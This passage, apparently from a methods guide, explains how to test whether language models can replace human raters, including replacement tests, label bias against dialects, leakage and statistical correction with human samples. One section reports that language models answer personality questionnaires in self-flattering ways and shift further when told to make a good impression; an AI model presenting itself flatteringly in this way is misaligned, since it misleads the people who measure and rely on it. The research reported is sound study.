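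The verdict also depends on the choice of test. On the 94 pairs of model and dataset where Omar and colleagues could run both the alt-test and AltRA-Test, the two tests gave the same verdict for 68. AltRA-Test passed nine models on irony, where the alt-test passed none, but only four on conversational safety, where the alt-test passed nine. This may be partly because the alt-test splits the data by rater, which reduces its statistical power when each person rated few items. The alt-test also doesn't correct for chance agreement, which helps models that favour the most common label. These datasets have no known answers, so nobody can say which verdicts were right.

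### What a passing model can still get wrong

When human raters barely agree with each other, a model can pass the test by being no worse than they are. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that assigned labels at random. It passed 62% to 92% of the time when human agreement was below 0.05, 6% to 12% of the time when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2.

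Random labels can pass the test when human agreement, *r*, is low. They lower the agreement of a three-person panel by about two thirds of *r*, which is less than the margin of 0.1 × (1 − *r*) whenever *r* is below about 0.13. Rating more items would therefore not prevent such passes, and could make them more common when *r* is just below 0.13. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below this. On one of these, a speech quality dataset with a human agreement of 0.05, all seven models passed with their best prompts, and those passes count towards the 95.

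A model can also pass these tests while making the same mistakes as the raters. If both the raters and the model read a sarcastic "Nice of you to join us" as a sincere welcome, their ratings will agree, and no test that uses human ratings as its standard can detect the mistake. This does no harm if the company wants to know how such raters react, but it matters if the raters come from the wrong population or the company wants to know what the writer meant.

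A less obvious danger is that a model with a systematic error can pass AltRA-Test. In the five-email example, replacing one rater's scores with those of the model that rates 1.2 points too high lowers alpha only from 0.53 to about 0.50, which is within the margin of 0.1 × (1 − 0.53), or 0.047. If the same pattern continued over enough emails, the model would pass, although it clearly loses to all three raters in the alt-test. Its high ratings widen the overall spread, which raises the disagreement expected by chance and offsets part of the disagreement that the model adds. A user who needs ratings at the right level should also compare the model's average with people's.

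Both tests compare the model with a single rater, but most users want to replace a whole panel. A model that barely passes would be a poor substitute for the average rating of six or seven people.

### Testing each group separately

AltRA-Test draws its panels from everyone who rated an item, so larger groups have more influence on the result. Omar and colleagues simulated ten raters in two groups with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it reproduced that group's views more accurately than the group's own members.

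The group-wise version runs the same test separately on each group's ratings. Omar and colleagues tried it on DICES-350, in which the same 123 people rated every conversation. They divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Of the four models that had passed with all raters pooled, only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

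Omar and colleagues conclude that the pooled test hid a mismatch with one group. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. All the failures were narrow, and a model with a 95% chance of passing in each group would have only about a 51% chance of passing in all 13, assuming the groups were independent. The Latinx raters also agreed with each other more than any other group did (0.25), so models had to meet a higher standard there. White raters agreed least (0.14). In eight of the 13 groups, agreement was below the 0.2 minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend, which makes the passes in those groups hard to interpret.

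The group-wise version also needs at least three ratings per item from each group. POPQUORN has too few Black and Asian raters per text for this, so researchers would have to collect more ratings first.

### Testing for too much agreement

Researchers who want to preserve disagreement among raters need a test that rejects models that make a panel more uniform. The equivalence version of AltRA-Test does this by requiring that agreement neither rise nor fall by more than the margin. A model that always returned the majority view would fail if it raised agreement by more than that.

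The stricter rule needs much more data. With *c* set to 0.125, a simulated model exactly as noisy as the human raters passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure could therefore mean that the model is worse than people, that it is more consistent than people, or that the sample was too small. A pass shows only that the model adds about as much disagreement as a person would, and that disagreement could be about the wrong items. Omar and colleagues leave to future work a test that compares whole distributions of ratings.

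*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* proposed an earlier test of equivalence, the Statistical Turing Test. It replaces each rater in turn with the model, recalculates alpha each time, and checks whether the average is close enough to the alpha of the all-human group. The allowed margin is the difference between that group's alpha and the alpha of a second group of people who rated the same items, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5. The margin is therefore based on how much human groups vary, but if the two groups happen to have nearly the same alpha, it shrinks to almost nothing and no model can pass.

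GPT-4o mini passed this test on film ratings and failed on the truthfulness of political statements. The agreement figures give little support to this contrast:

| Task | Human alpha | With the model | With random labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Truthfulness of statements | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

On truthfulness, the model barely changed alpha, but it failed the equivalence test because the estimates were noisy. The margin had a standard deviation of 0.030 between runs. Even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, partly because each replacement affected one of 43 raters, and partly because the human raters hardly agreed to begin with. A failed equivalence test isn't evidence of a difference, so this result doesn't support the researchers' argument that fact-checking is harder to imitate than taste in films, though the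 argument may be true.

The *p*-values for film ratings also tended to fall as the researchers ran more resamples, which they interpreted as growing stability. But extra resamples add no information about people, so they shouldn't make a result more significant.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

All these tests assume that a person's rating shows what the person thinks. This assumption fails when a rater finds two answers reasonable but has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. They distinguish forced choice, in which raters select one answer, from response sets, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

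Suppose 40% of raters think "Nice of you to join us" in an email can only be polite, while 60% think that both "polite" and "impolite" are defensible. If four in five of the second group choose "polite" when forced to pick one, 88% of all raters will choose it. If only one in five do, 52% will. Raters hold the same views in both cases, but they appear to mostly agree in the first and to be almost evenly split in the second.

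Guerdan and colleagues express this as a formula with three parts:

forced choices = **F** × (**E** × views)

The views are the shares of raters who would accept each set of answers after careful thought. **E** is a table of probabilities that describes mistakes, such as overlooking a reasonable answer, and **F** describes how people choose from the answers they accept. In the example nobody makes mistakes, and the whole difference between 88% and 52% comes from **F**.

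The distinction can change whether a company sends the email. If it wants to hold back any email that at least half of readers could reasonably find impolite, it should hold this one back, because 60% accept that reading. Forced choices would show only 12% or 48%, so the company would send it. A model that also labels the email "polite" would look accurate but make the same mistake.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether comments are toxic. The model that looked best under common validation methods performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows a comment to have several defensible ratings. They also show that a model can rank near the top under one kind of method and near the bottom under the other, because people and models may resolve the same ambiguity differently.

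The alt-test and AltRA-Test normally use forced choices, so they have the same weakness. A model that rates the email impolite would score worse than most raters, even though 60% of raters would accept its answer. Researchers can avoid this by asking raters to mark every rating they find defensible. For a yes-or-no question, they can instead add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

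### How many items and raters to use

The requirements are modest for the basic tests and grow quickly for the stricter ones.

| Test | Human ratings | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-test | At least three people who rate the same items | 50 to 100, or 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1 |
| AltRA-Test | At least three ratings per item, from anyone | About 100 |
| AltRA-Test by group | At least three ratings per item from each group | About 100 for each group |
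| AltRA-Test for equivalence | At least three ratings per item | More than 300 |
| Statistical Turing Test | Two groups of at least two people | At least 80, but probably about 240 |

The minimum of 80 for the Statistical Turing Test appears to be a mistake. The formula requires a *z*-score, which is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence, but the researchers entered 0.95. With 1.645, the minimum is about 240.

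For AltRA-Test, 100 items is roughly a minimum. In the simulations, models that were better than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Yes-or-no labels need more items, since these models passed only 82% of the time even with 200. In the real datasets, models that passed with 300 items typically needed about 111. That figure leaves out models that never passed, some of which might have passed with a larger sample.

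The company with 100,000 emails could have three people rate each email in a sample of 200. At the pay and speed assumed earlier, the 600 ratings would cost about $31 in wages, compared with $35,000 for rating all the emails. Testing four demographic groups separately would take 2,400 ratings and cost about $125 in wages, and the company would also have to recruit enough people from each group.

The company should draw the 200 emails at random from the ones it wants to rate, because passing the test on unusually clear emails wouldn't show that the model can rate the others. It should also choose the model, the prompt and the margin before running the test. If it wants to compare several prompts, it can use a separate set of rated emails and then test only the best one on the 200.

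## Model ratings as labels and features for classifiers

A company may have a model good enough to rate its emails but not want to pay to run it on every one. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, estimate that using GPT-4 to label one study's 6.2 million tweets on four qualities would have cost nearly $9,000. It is cheaper to have the model label a few thousand texts and train a small classifier on the results. The company can also use the ratings as features, the inputs from which a classifier predicts something else, such as whether an email will get a reply. Errors that make ratings useless as labels may do no harm when the ratings are used as features.

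### How a classifier copies a model's errors

Suppose the company takes 500 messages from each of two groups of staff, A and B, and people would call 20% of each group's messages impolite. A language model misses 10% of the impolite messages in each group. It also wrongly flags 5% of the polite messages in group A and 15% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Impolite according to people | 100 | 100 |
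| Impolite messages the model flags | 90 | 90 |
| Polite messages the model flags | 20 | 60 |
| All messages the model flags | 110 | 150 |
| Model's accuracy | 94% | 86% |

A classifier that learns these labels perfectly matches all of them but only 90% of people's ratings, because it repeats all 100 of the model's errors. It also flags 22% of group A's messages and 30% of group B's as impolite, although the true shares are equal. Of the messages it flags in group B, 40% are polite.

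Leaving group membership out of the training data wouldn't help. If the model saw only the text, then whatever led it to flag more of group B's polite messages is in the text, and the classifier can learn it too.

Errors that are equally common in both groups distort a comparison less, and they can't create a gap where none exists. If 30% of group B's messages were truly impolite and the model had group A's error rates in both groups, catching 90% of impolite messages and wrongly flagging 5% of polite ones, it would flag 22% of group A's messages and 30.5% of group B's. The true gap of 10 points would shrink to 8.5, because equal error rates multiply the gap by the difference between those two rates (0.90 − 0.05).

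### Classifiers trained on model labels and human labels

Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 labelling tasks from published social science. The data came from password-protected archives, so it was unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. For each task, they trained small classifiers on either 1,000 human labels or 1,000 GPT-4 labels, then tested them on 1,000 other human-labelled texts. The table shows the median results for BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for classification.

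| Training labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 from people | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 from people | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. The two classifiers have similar F1 scores, but one flags too many texts and the other too few. Recall divided by precision gives the number of texts flagged relative to the true number. By this rough calculation, the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels flags about one and a half times as many texts as it should, and the one trained on human labels flags about three quarters as many as it should. Both could be useful for finding texts that someone will then check, but they should not be used to count the texts in the category.

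A more recent experiment is closer to social ratings. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tested the classifiers on about 1,020 comments, each labelled by at least three people. The table shows results averaged over four small language models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

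| Source of training labels | Labels | Labelling cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | Own hardware | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Own hardware | 0.74 |

The model labels were about as useful as the human ones, at a tenth of the price or less. Only about 220 of the test comments were hostile, so the differences are too small to support a ranking. The comparison also put the human labels at a disadvantage, because each training comment was labeled by just one person, while the test used the majority view of several raters, who often disagreed. The experiment therefore shows only that a strong model can replace one crowd worker per comment.

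The prompt mattered too. Hakimi and colleagues split the task into two questions, whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. They did this because people in a pilot had agreed poorly on a single question. When they asked GPT-5.2 a single overall question instead, it flagged 30% of the comments rather than 22%, and classifiers trained on 3,800 of those labels scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower. With the single question, the model seems to have treated any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile.

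In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) got much worse results with two small models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Classifiers trained on the models' labels did almost as well as those trained on human labels at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. But on tweets containing hate speech or offensive language, macro-F1 fell from 0.75 with human labels to 0.65 with the 3-billion model's labels and 0.57 with the 7-billion model's. The classifiers were also less stable across five training runs, with 88% of predictions staying the same with human labels, 47% with the 3-billion model's and 77% with the 7-billion model's.

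The quality of the labelling model probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments, but Lu and Smith also set a harder comparison, because their human training labels came from the same source as the test labels. They explain why adding more model labels stops helping after a while:

classifier's error ≈ distance from people's labels to the model's + distance from the model's labels to the classifier's predictions

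More training data reduces only the second distance. In the example with two groups, that distance is already zero, so the classifier would still be wrong about 10% of messages after training on a million more.

Replacing some of a model's labels with human ones can improve results, depending on which labels are replaced. Lu and Smith gave the 7-billion-parameter model several prompts with different examples and used human labels wherever its answers changed. This raised macro-F1 on the tweets from 0.57 to 0.74, almost the level reached with human labels alone. Replacing the labels the model was least certain of, judging by its probabilities, raised it only to 0.61. A changed answer may be a better sign of error than a low probability, but testing this would require replacing the same number of labels with each method.

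A classifier can also do better than the model that labelled its training data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes media bias classifiers that were trained on 48,330 model labels and outscored the labelling models by 5–9%. A majority vote among several models removed some isolated mistakes from the labels, and the classifiers could smooth out others.

### Bias against groups

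A gap like the invented one between groups A and B also occurs in practice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) used pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. Nineteen models answered yes-or-no questions about each text.

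| Question | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models showing this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The change for toxicity is about as large as the difference in false flags between groups A and B. A classifier trained on such labels would probably flag more messages from people who write in this dialect. Changing only the names in the texts had far smaller effects. Texts with names associated with Black people got a "yes" for aggression about one point more often than the same texts with names associated with White people.

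Törnberg didn't ask people to rate the same texts, so the experiment shows that models penalise the dialect, but not whether they penalise it more than human raters would. Human labels can carry the same bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on human-labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Raters who knew the likely dialect of a tweet were less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias came from missing context. Using human raters instead of the model would fix the problem only if those raters understood the dialect.

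The bias can also involve an ordinary word, such as "you", rather than a recognised group. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared model labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments on news articles. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar form of address, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

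This creates a false finding about how arguments develop, because replies deep in a thread address someone more often than opening comments do. By Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while by the crowd's labels it falls by 0.12 points. Changing "you" to the third person removed two thirds of the false rise, which is good evidence that the wording caused it. The company's emails are full of "you", so it should check for the same error before it compares, say, long email threads with short ones.

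Overall agreement with people doesn't reveal such errors. When Yue had two models each flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than the open model Gemma 3 (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). But Haiku's labels still showed toxicity rising through a thread, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling.

Hakimi and colleagues found a similar problem on one topic, border control. GPT-5.2 flagged a share of these comments 49 percentage points higher than people did, and Qwen3.5 flagged a share 55 points higher. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores noticeably, but a party that mostly discussed borders would look far more hostile than it was.

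A classifier may end up more or less biased than the model that supplied its labels. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that training one model on another's outputs can make it rely more on misleading cues, and that using a larger source model didn't solve this. *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) found that the trained model can be fairer than its source, in experiments that included a hate speech dataset. Both studied training on the source model's probabilities, which carry more information than plain labels. Their results are a reason to measure the classifier's bias directly rather than assume it matches the bias in the labels.

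### Why people must rate the final test set

Suppose the company trains a second classifier that agrees with people on all 1,000 messages from groups A and B. It scores 90% against the model's labels, while the classifier that copied all of the model's mistakes scores 100%. If the company used the model's labels for testing, it would choose the worse classifier.

This evaluation is circular because it measures how well the classifier imitates the model, and adding more test messages doesn't change that. The company can train on model labels, but it needs human ratings to find out whether the training worked.

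The human-rated messages also have to stay out of every earlier step. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends excluding them from both the prompt examples and the training data. It also suggests that people could save time by checking labels drafted by a strong model. That is risky for a final test, because someone who sees "impolite" next to a borderline message may accept it. Raters who don't see the model's label avoid this.

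The test needs enough messages from each group. If group B wrote only a tenth of the company's messages, a random sample of 200 would include about 16 polite messages from that group, and the model would wrongly flag two or three of them, too few to distinguish from chance. Törnberg makes the same point about standard checks on small samples. With 250 messages from each group, the estimated difference in false flags would be about 10 points, give or take 6, which is enough to detect the problem but not to measure it precisely.

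Hakimi and colleagues also measured how confident their classifiers were when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with confidence above 90%. The share was 11–30% with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5 labels. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels. Some of the extra confidence may come from the larger training sets, and some from the labels themselves, since one model's labels are more consistent than those of six people.

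### Features that predict well and explain badly

Suppose that each extra point of politeness, as people rate it, raises the chance of a reply within a day by 10 percentage points. The company doesn't have people's ratings, so it fits a straight line to the model's ratings and the replies. The slope of that line, its coefficient, should be 10. What the company gets is:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × correlation / compression

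The correlation and the ratio of spreads, or compression, both compare the model's ratings with the consensus. The formula follows from the definition of a slope as the covariance of the rating and the outcome divided by the variance of the rating. It assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to replies.

In the table, the consensus ratings have a standard deviation of one point. People's ratings could explain some of the variation in replies, and the last column, which is the square of the correlation, shows how much of that variation the model's ratings could still explain.

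| Model's ratings | Correlation | Compression | Estimated coefficient | Predictive value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 100% |
| 1.2 points too high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 100% |
| Half the spread | 1.00 | 0.50 | 20 | 100% |
| Random error of 0.5 points | 0.89 | 1.12 | 8 | 80% |
| Half the spread, and random error of 0.5 points | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10 | 50% |

Compressing the ratings by half doubles the coefficient but doesn't change the predictions, because the classifier multiplies differences half as large by a number twice as large. A manager who used the coefficient to decide how to write emails would expect twice the benefit from a politer one. Random error shrinks the coefficient. In the last row of the table the two errors cancel, so the worst predictor has exactly the right coefficient. A plausible coefficient is therefore no evidence that the ratings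 are good.

Rating errors that are related to the outcome can bias the coefficient on politeness in any direction. Suppose the model underrates the politeness of messages from group B, and group B also gets fewer replies because it works in a different time zone. The rating then carries information about the time zone, which improves the prediction, but the coefficient on politeness now includes an effect of the time zone.

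*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) had a GPT model classify prompts as polite or not, and used the labels to estimate how politeness relates to the number of tokens a model writes in reply. It repeated the analysis with LIWC, a program that scores texts by the words they contain, and found that replies were about five tokens shorter for each extra point of politeness. It also repeated the analysis on only the prompts that both methods classified the same way. These checks make it less likely that the result is a quirk of one program. But both methods may respond to "please" and "thank you" and miss other kinds of politeness, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human ratings.

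### Whether the features beat the plain text

A language model rates an email using text that the downstream classifier could also take as input, so the rating adds no new facts. The rating helps only if the classifier would otherwise fail to infer it from the text, which is most likely when the classifier has few training examples.

*Social Orientation* (Morrill, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on discussions among Wikipedia editors and Reddit users, half of which ended in a personal attack or similar breakdown. GPT-4 tagged each Wikipedia comment with one of eight stances towards others, such as "Cold" or "Warm-Agreeable", which is defined partly as being polite and courteous. The researchers then trained a small model to imitate GPT-4's tagging and used it to tag comments from both sites. The table shows how often classifiers correctly predicted from the earlier comments whether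 a discussion would break down. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Discussions | Share of training data | Text only | Text and tags | Tags only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10% | 55.3% | 55.5% | 62.1% |
| Wikipedia | All | 64.5% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Reddit | 10% | 57.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Reddit | All | 64.8% | 65.0% | 62.7% |

With about 400 Reddit discussions for training, a simple formula based on tag counts scored five points higher than a neural network that used the text. With ten times as many, the network did as well as the formula, and adding tags to the text brought no statistically significant gain on either site. The network was DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, so a stronger language model might benefit even less from the tags.

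GPT-4's tags matched those of human annotators for only 20–30% of comments, while people matched each other for 47–59%. Most disagreements were between neighbouring tags, such as "Cold" and "Arrogant-Calculating", and confusing those two does little harm if both are warning signs. So a tag can be a useful feature for a classifier even though it would be a very poor replacement for a human rating.

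Other systems give less direct evidence. *SADAS* (2024), an assistant for conversations between people from different cultures, detects violations of social norms with a simple classifier that combines the outputs of two language models. It outperformed the other methods tested, but this shows the value of a second model rather than of adding ratings to text. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) used a model to predict whether discussions on GitHub, a site for software projects, would turn toxic, based on summaries of them. Dropping sentiment and tone from the summaries lowered F1 by 7.8%, more than dropping any other component did. This test compared two kinds of summary, so it doesn't show that either works better than the full discussion.

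Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, compared features rated by a language model, such as how much substance a review contains, with word counts and with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used these to predict the success of crowdfunding projects, the helpfulness of book reviews and the quality of programming questions. The rated features were the best single addition for the first two tasks, and embeddings were the best for the third. Combining all three worked best on every task. This suggests that ratings are more useful alongside the text than in place of it, although none of the three tasks depends mainly on manners.

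### Leakage

Suppose the company has the model rate old emails for politeness and shows it each email with the rest of the thread. If the next message begins "Thanks for asking so nicely", the model will probably give a higher rating. The rating then contains information about whether someone replied, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. This problem, called leakage, will make the classifier do very well on old emails and much worse on new ones, which have no replies yet.

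Morrill and colleagues' results may include some leakage. Adding GPT-4's own tags to the text raised accuracy on Wikipedia by 3.8 points, to 68.3%, while the small tagger's tags raised it by only 0.8. GPT-4 tagged the comments of a conversation together, so if the conversations it saw still ended with the personal attack, it could have tagged the earlier comments as colder because of the attack. The simpler explanation is that GPT-4's tags were better than those of the small tagger, which imitated GPT-4 but matched its tags only 35% of the time. Tagging each comment again with only the earlier ones visible would settle the question.

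Outcomes can also leak through the choice of features. Barlier and Skrlj gave a language model pairs of cases that their classifier had ranked wrongly, along with the true outcomes, and asked it for new features to separate them. After 15 rounds of about 90 suggestions each, they kept the ten features that most improved the score. The best ten of more than 1,000 will include some that fit those cases by luck, so the final score should come from cases not used in the search.

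The rating model may even have memorized the outcome during training if the old data are public. The safest test uses emails sent after the model's training ended and rates them before anyone knows whether they got a reply.

### When the rating model changes

A classifier trained on model labels no longer needs the model after training, but one that uses model ratings as features needs a new rating for every email it classifies. Those ratings cost money, and a change to the rating model, which can considerably alter how severely it rates, also changes the classifier's predictions.

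Suppose the first model's ratings have half the spread of people's ratings, so the classifier has learned to add 20 percentage points for each point of politeness. If the provider then releases a better model whose ratings have the same spread as people's, the classifier will still add 20 percentage points for each point, which makes every difference twice as large as it should be. Its predictions will be worse with the more accurate ratings until the company retrains it.

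Labels can change slightly even without a new model version. When Yue had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments in a later batch, 2.4% of the labels changed. That is too few to matter for most classifiers, and it gives a baseline for spotting a real change. If 10% of labels differ on a fixed set of emails, the company should investigate.

A company can avoid the dependence by copying the rating model into a small one that it controls, as Morrill and colleagues did with their tagger, though this adds a second layer of errors. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, used the language model only to prepare training data. It labelled what each comment in a discussion does, such as complaining, agreeing or criticising, and they trained a classifier to predict those labels as well as whether the discussion would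 turn hostile. After training, the classifier needs only the text. Predictions improved on all three datasets, mostly when there was little training data or when the classifier was used on a different website. Morrill and colleagues' tags helped in the same circumstances, but this method avoids their running costs.

### Checking ratings before building on them

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, wanted to build a personality questionnaire for language models, which tend to give answers that make them look good. To counter this, they made the model choose between two equally desirable statements. They therefore needed a social desirability rating for each of 100 statements, such as "Respect others" and "Have a sharp tongue".

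GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every statement 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9. The ratings barely changed between repetitions, and the two models' averages correlated at 0.99. The models were consistent, but they could still share mistakes. Before relying on their ratings, the researchers had both models rate the desirability of 100 adjectives, drawn at random from a published list of 500 that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

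This was a sensible check. It was cheap and used existing human ratings, and the researchers chose the words at random, so they couldn't pick easy ones. Correlation was also a reasonable measure, because a model that rates everything a point too high would still match the right statements.

But the questionnaire needs more precise ratings than the check can support. Okada and colleagues matched 30 pairs of statements so closely that the model ratings within a pair differ by 0.03 points on average and never by more than 0.18. With a correlation of 0.95, the typical error is about 0.31 times the standard deviation of the ratings. That standard deviation is about 2.9 for the chosen statements, so the typical error is about 0.9 points. People's ratings of two statements with identical model ratings would then differ by about one point on average. This estimate assumes that the models are as accurate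 on whole statements as on single adjectives, which the check didn't test.

The questionnaire is meant for language models, so the ratings behind it may not need to match people's views closely. When Okada and colleagues told nine models to make a good impression, scores on an ordinary rating scale shifted significantly in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and personality trait. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The pairs had to look equally flattering to language models, and two of the nine models had supplied the ratings. Researchers who wanted to give the questionnaire to people would first need people to rate the statements.

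*Alexandria* (2025) similarly checked a model for a system that reorders social media feeds by the values that posts express. For each value, the researchers compared the model's ratings of 30 posts with the average of people's ratings. The model was closer to that average than individual raters were for 10 of the 12 values. Each sample had equal numbers of posts that the model had rated as not, weakly and strongly expressing the value, so rare values were well represented. The posts were real, like those the system would rate. The company should likewise check the model on its own emails, because a model that rates the word "rude" correctly may still misjudge a rude email.

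## Correcting estimates with a sample of human ratings

Suppose a company wants to know the average politeness of 10,000 emails on a scale from 1 to 5. Half come from sales and half from support, and people would give each half an average of 3.35. A language model rates the sales emails 0.35 points too high on average and the support emails 0.15 points too high. Its averages are therefore 3.70 for sales, 3.50 for support and 3.60 overall.

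The company would overestimate how polite people find its emails and wrongly conclude that sales staff write more politely than support staff. Having the model rate more emails wouldn't correct either error. If the model's ratings have a variance of 0.80, the standard error of their average is √(0.80/10,000), or 0.009. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.58 to 3.62, well above 3.35, and the false difference between departments is about 11 times its standard error.

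If people also rate a random sample of the emails, the company can estimate the model's average error and remove it.

### How often proxy ratings lead to wrong conclusions

High accuracy doesn't prevent this problem. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the labels were right 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals for a regression based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

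*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) gives an early real example. It uses interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi neighbours talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists labelled 789 interviews, and the paper compares 19 of their labels with those of ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2. Secular aspirations came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's.

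For many of the labels, the models' errors were related to who was speaking, such as whether they were a refugee. These errors changed the conclusions. The sociologists' labels showed that refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than their neighbours, while ChatGPT's showed no significant difference. ChatGPT's labels also linked low ambitions to having a son as the eldest child, which the sociologists' labels did not. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels had errors related to the speaker for only one of the 19 labels, about what chance would produce. All three language models are now old, and they worked from machine translations, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is today.

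*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often model labels led to wrong conclusions, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted an error when the two led to different conclusions at the usual 5% significance level.

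| Source of labels | Finds a difference that human labels don't show | Misses a difference that human labels show | Reverses a difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall figure is half the sum of the other three, so that hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally. Larger models missed fewer real differences than smaller models but produced about as many false differences. Random labels produced far fewer false differences, which suggests that the models' errors were often related to the groups being compared.

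Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.06 and the model's give 0.04, the study counts this as a false finding, although the two results are nearly the same. False findings were most common in such borderline cases, at close to 70%. But errors remained frequent far from the threshold, and even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 40% on average.

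General features of a prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, and no style of prompt reliably prevented wrong conclusions. Yet individual combinations of model and prompt often gave different answers to the same question, so someone who tried them all could usually get the answer they wanted. At least one combination produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and a significant difference in the wrong direction for 68% of those where one did.

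These percentages are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations, and trying that many will produce some false findings by chance. But even with only the seven best models, a false finding was still possible for 70% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. The researchers recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and reporting every combination tried. They also found that passing a replacement test doesn't guarantee correct conclusions.

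### The simplest correction

For any set of emails, the following is true by arithmetic:

average human rating = average model rating + average gap

The gap for an email is the human rating minus the model's rating. The company knows the model's average rating for all 10,000 emails. It can estimate the average gap by having people rate a reference sample, which is a subset of the emails drawn with known probabilities.

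Suppose it draws 200 emails at random, one person rates each, and the average gap is −0.25. The corrected estimate is 3.60 − 0.25, or 3.35. Its standard error has one part for each average:

standard error = √(variance of model ratings / number of emails + variance of gaps / size of reference sample)

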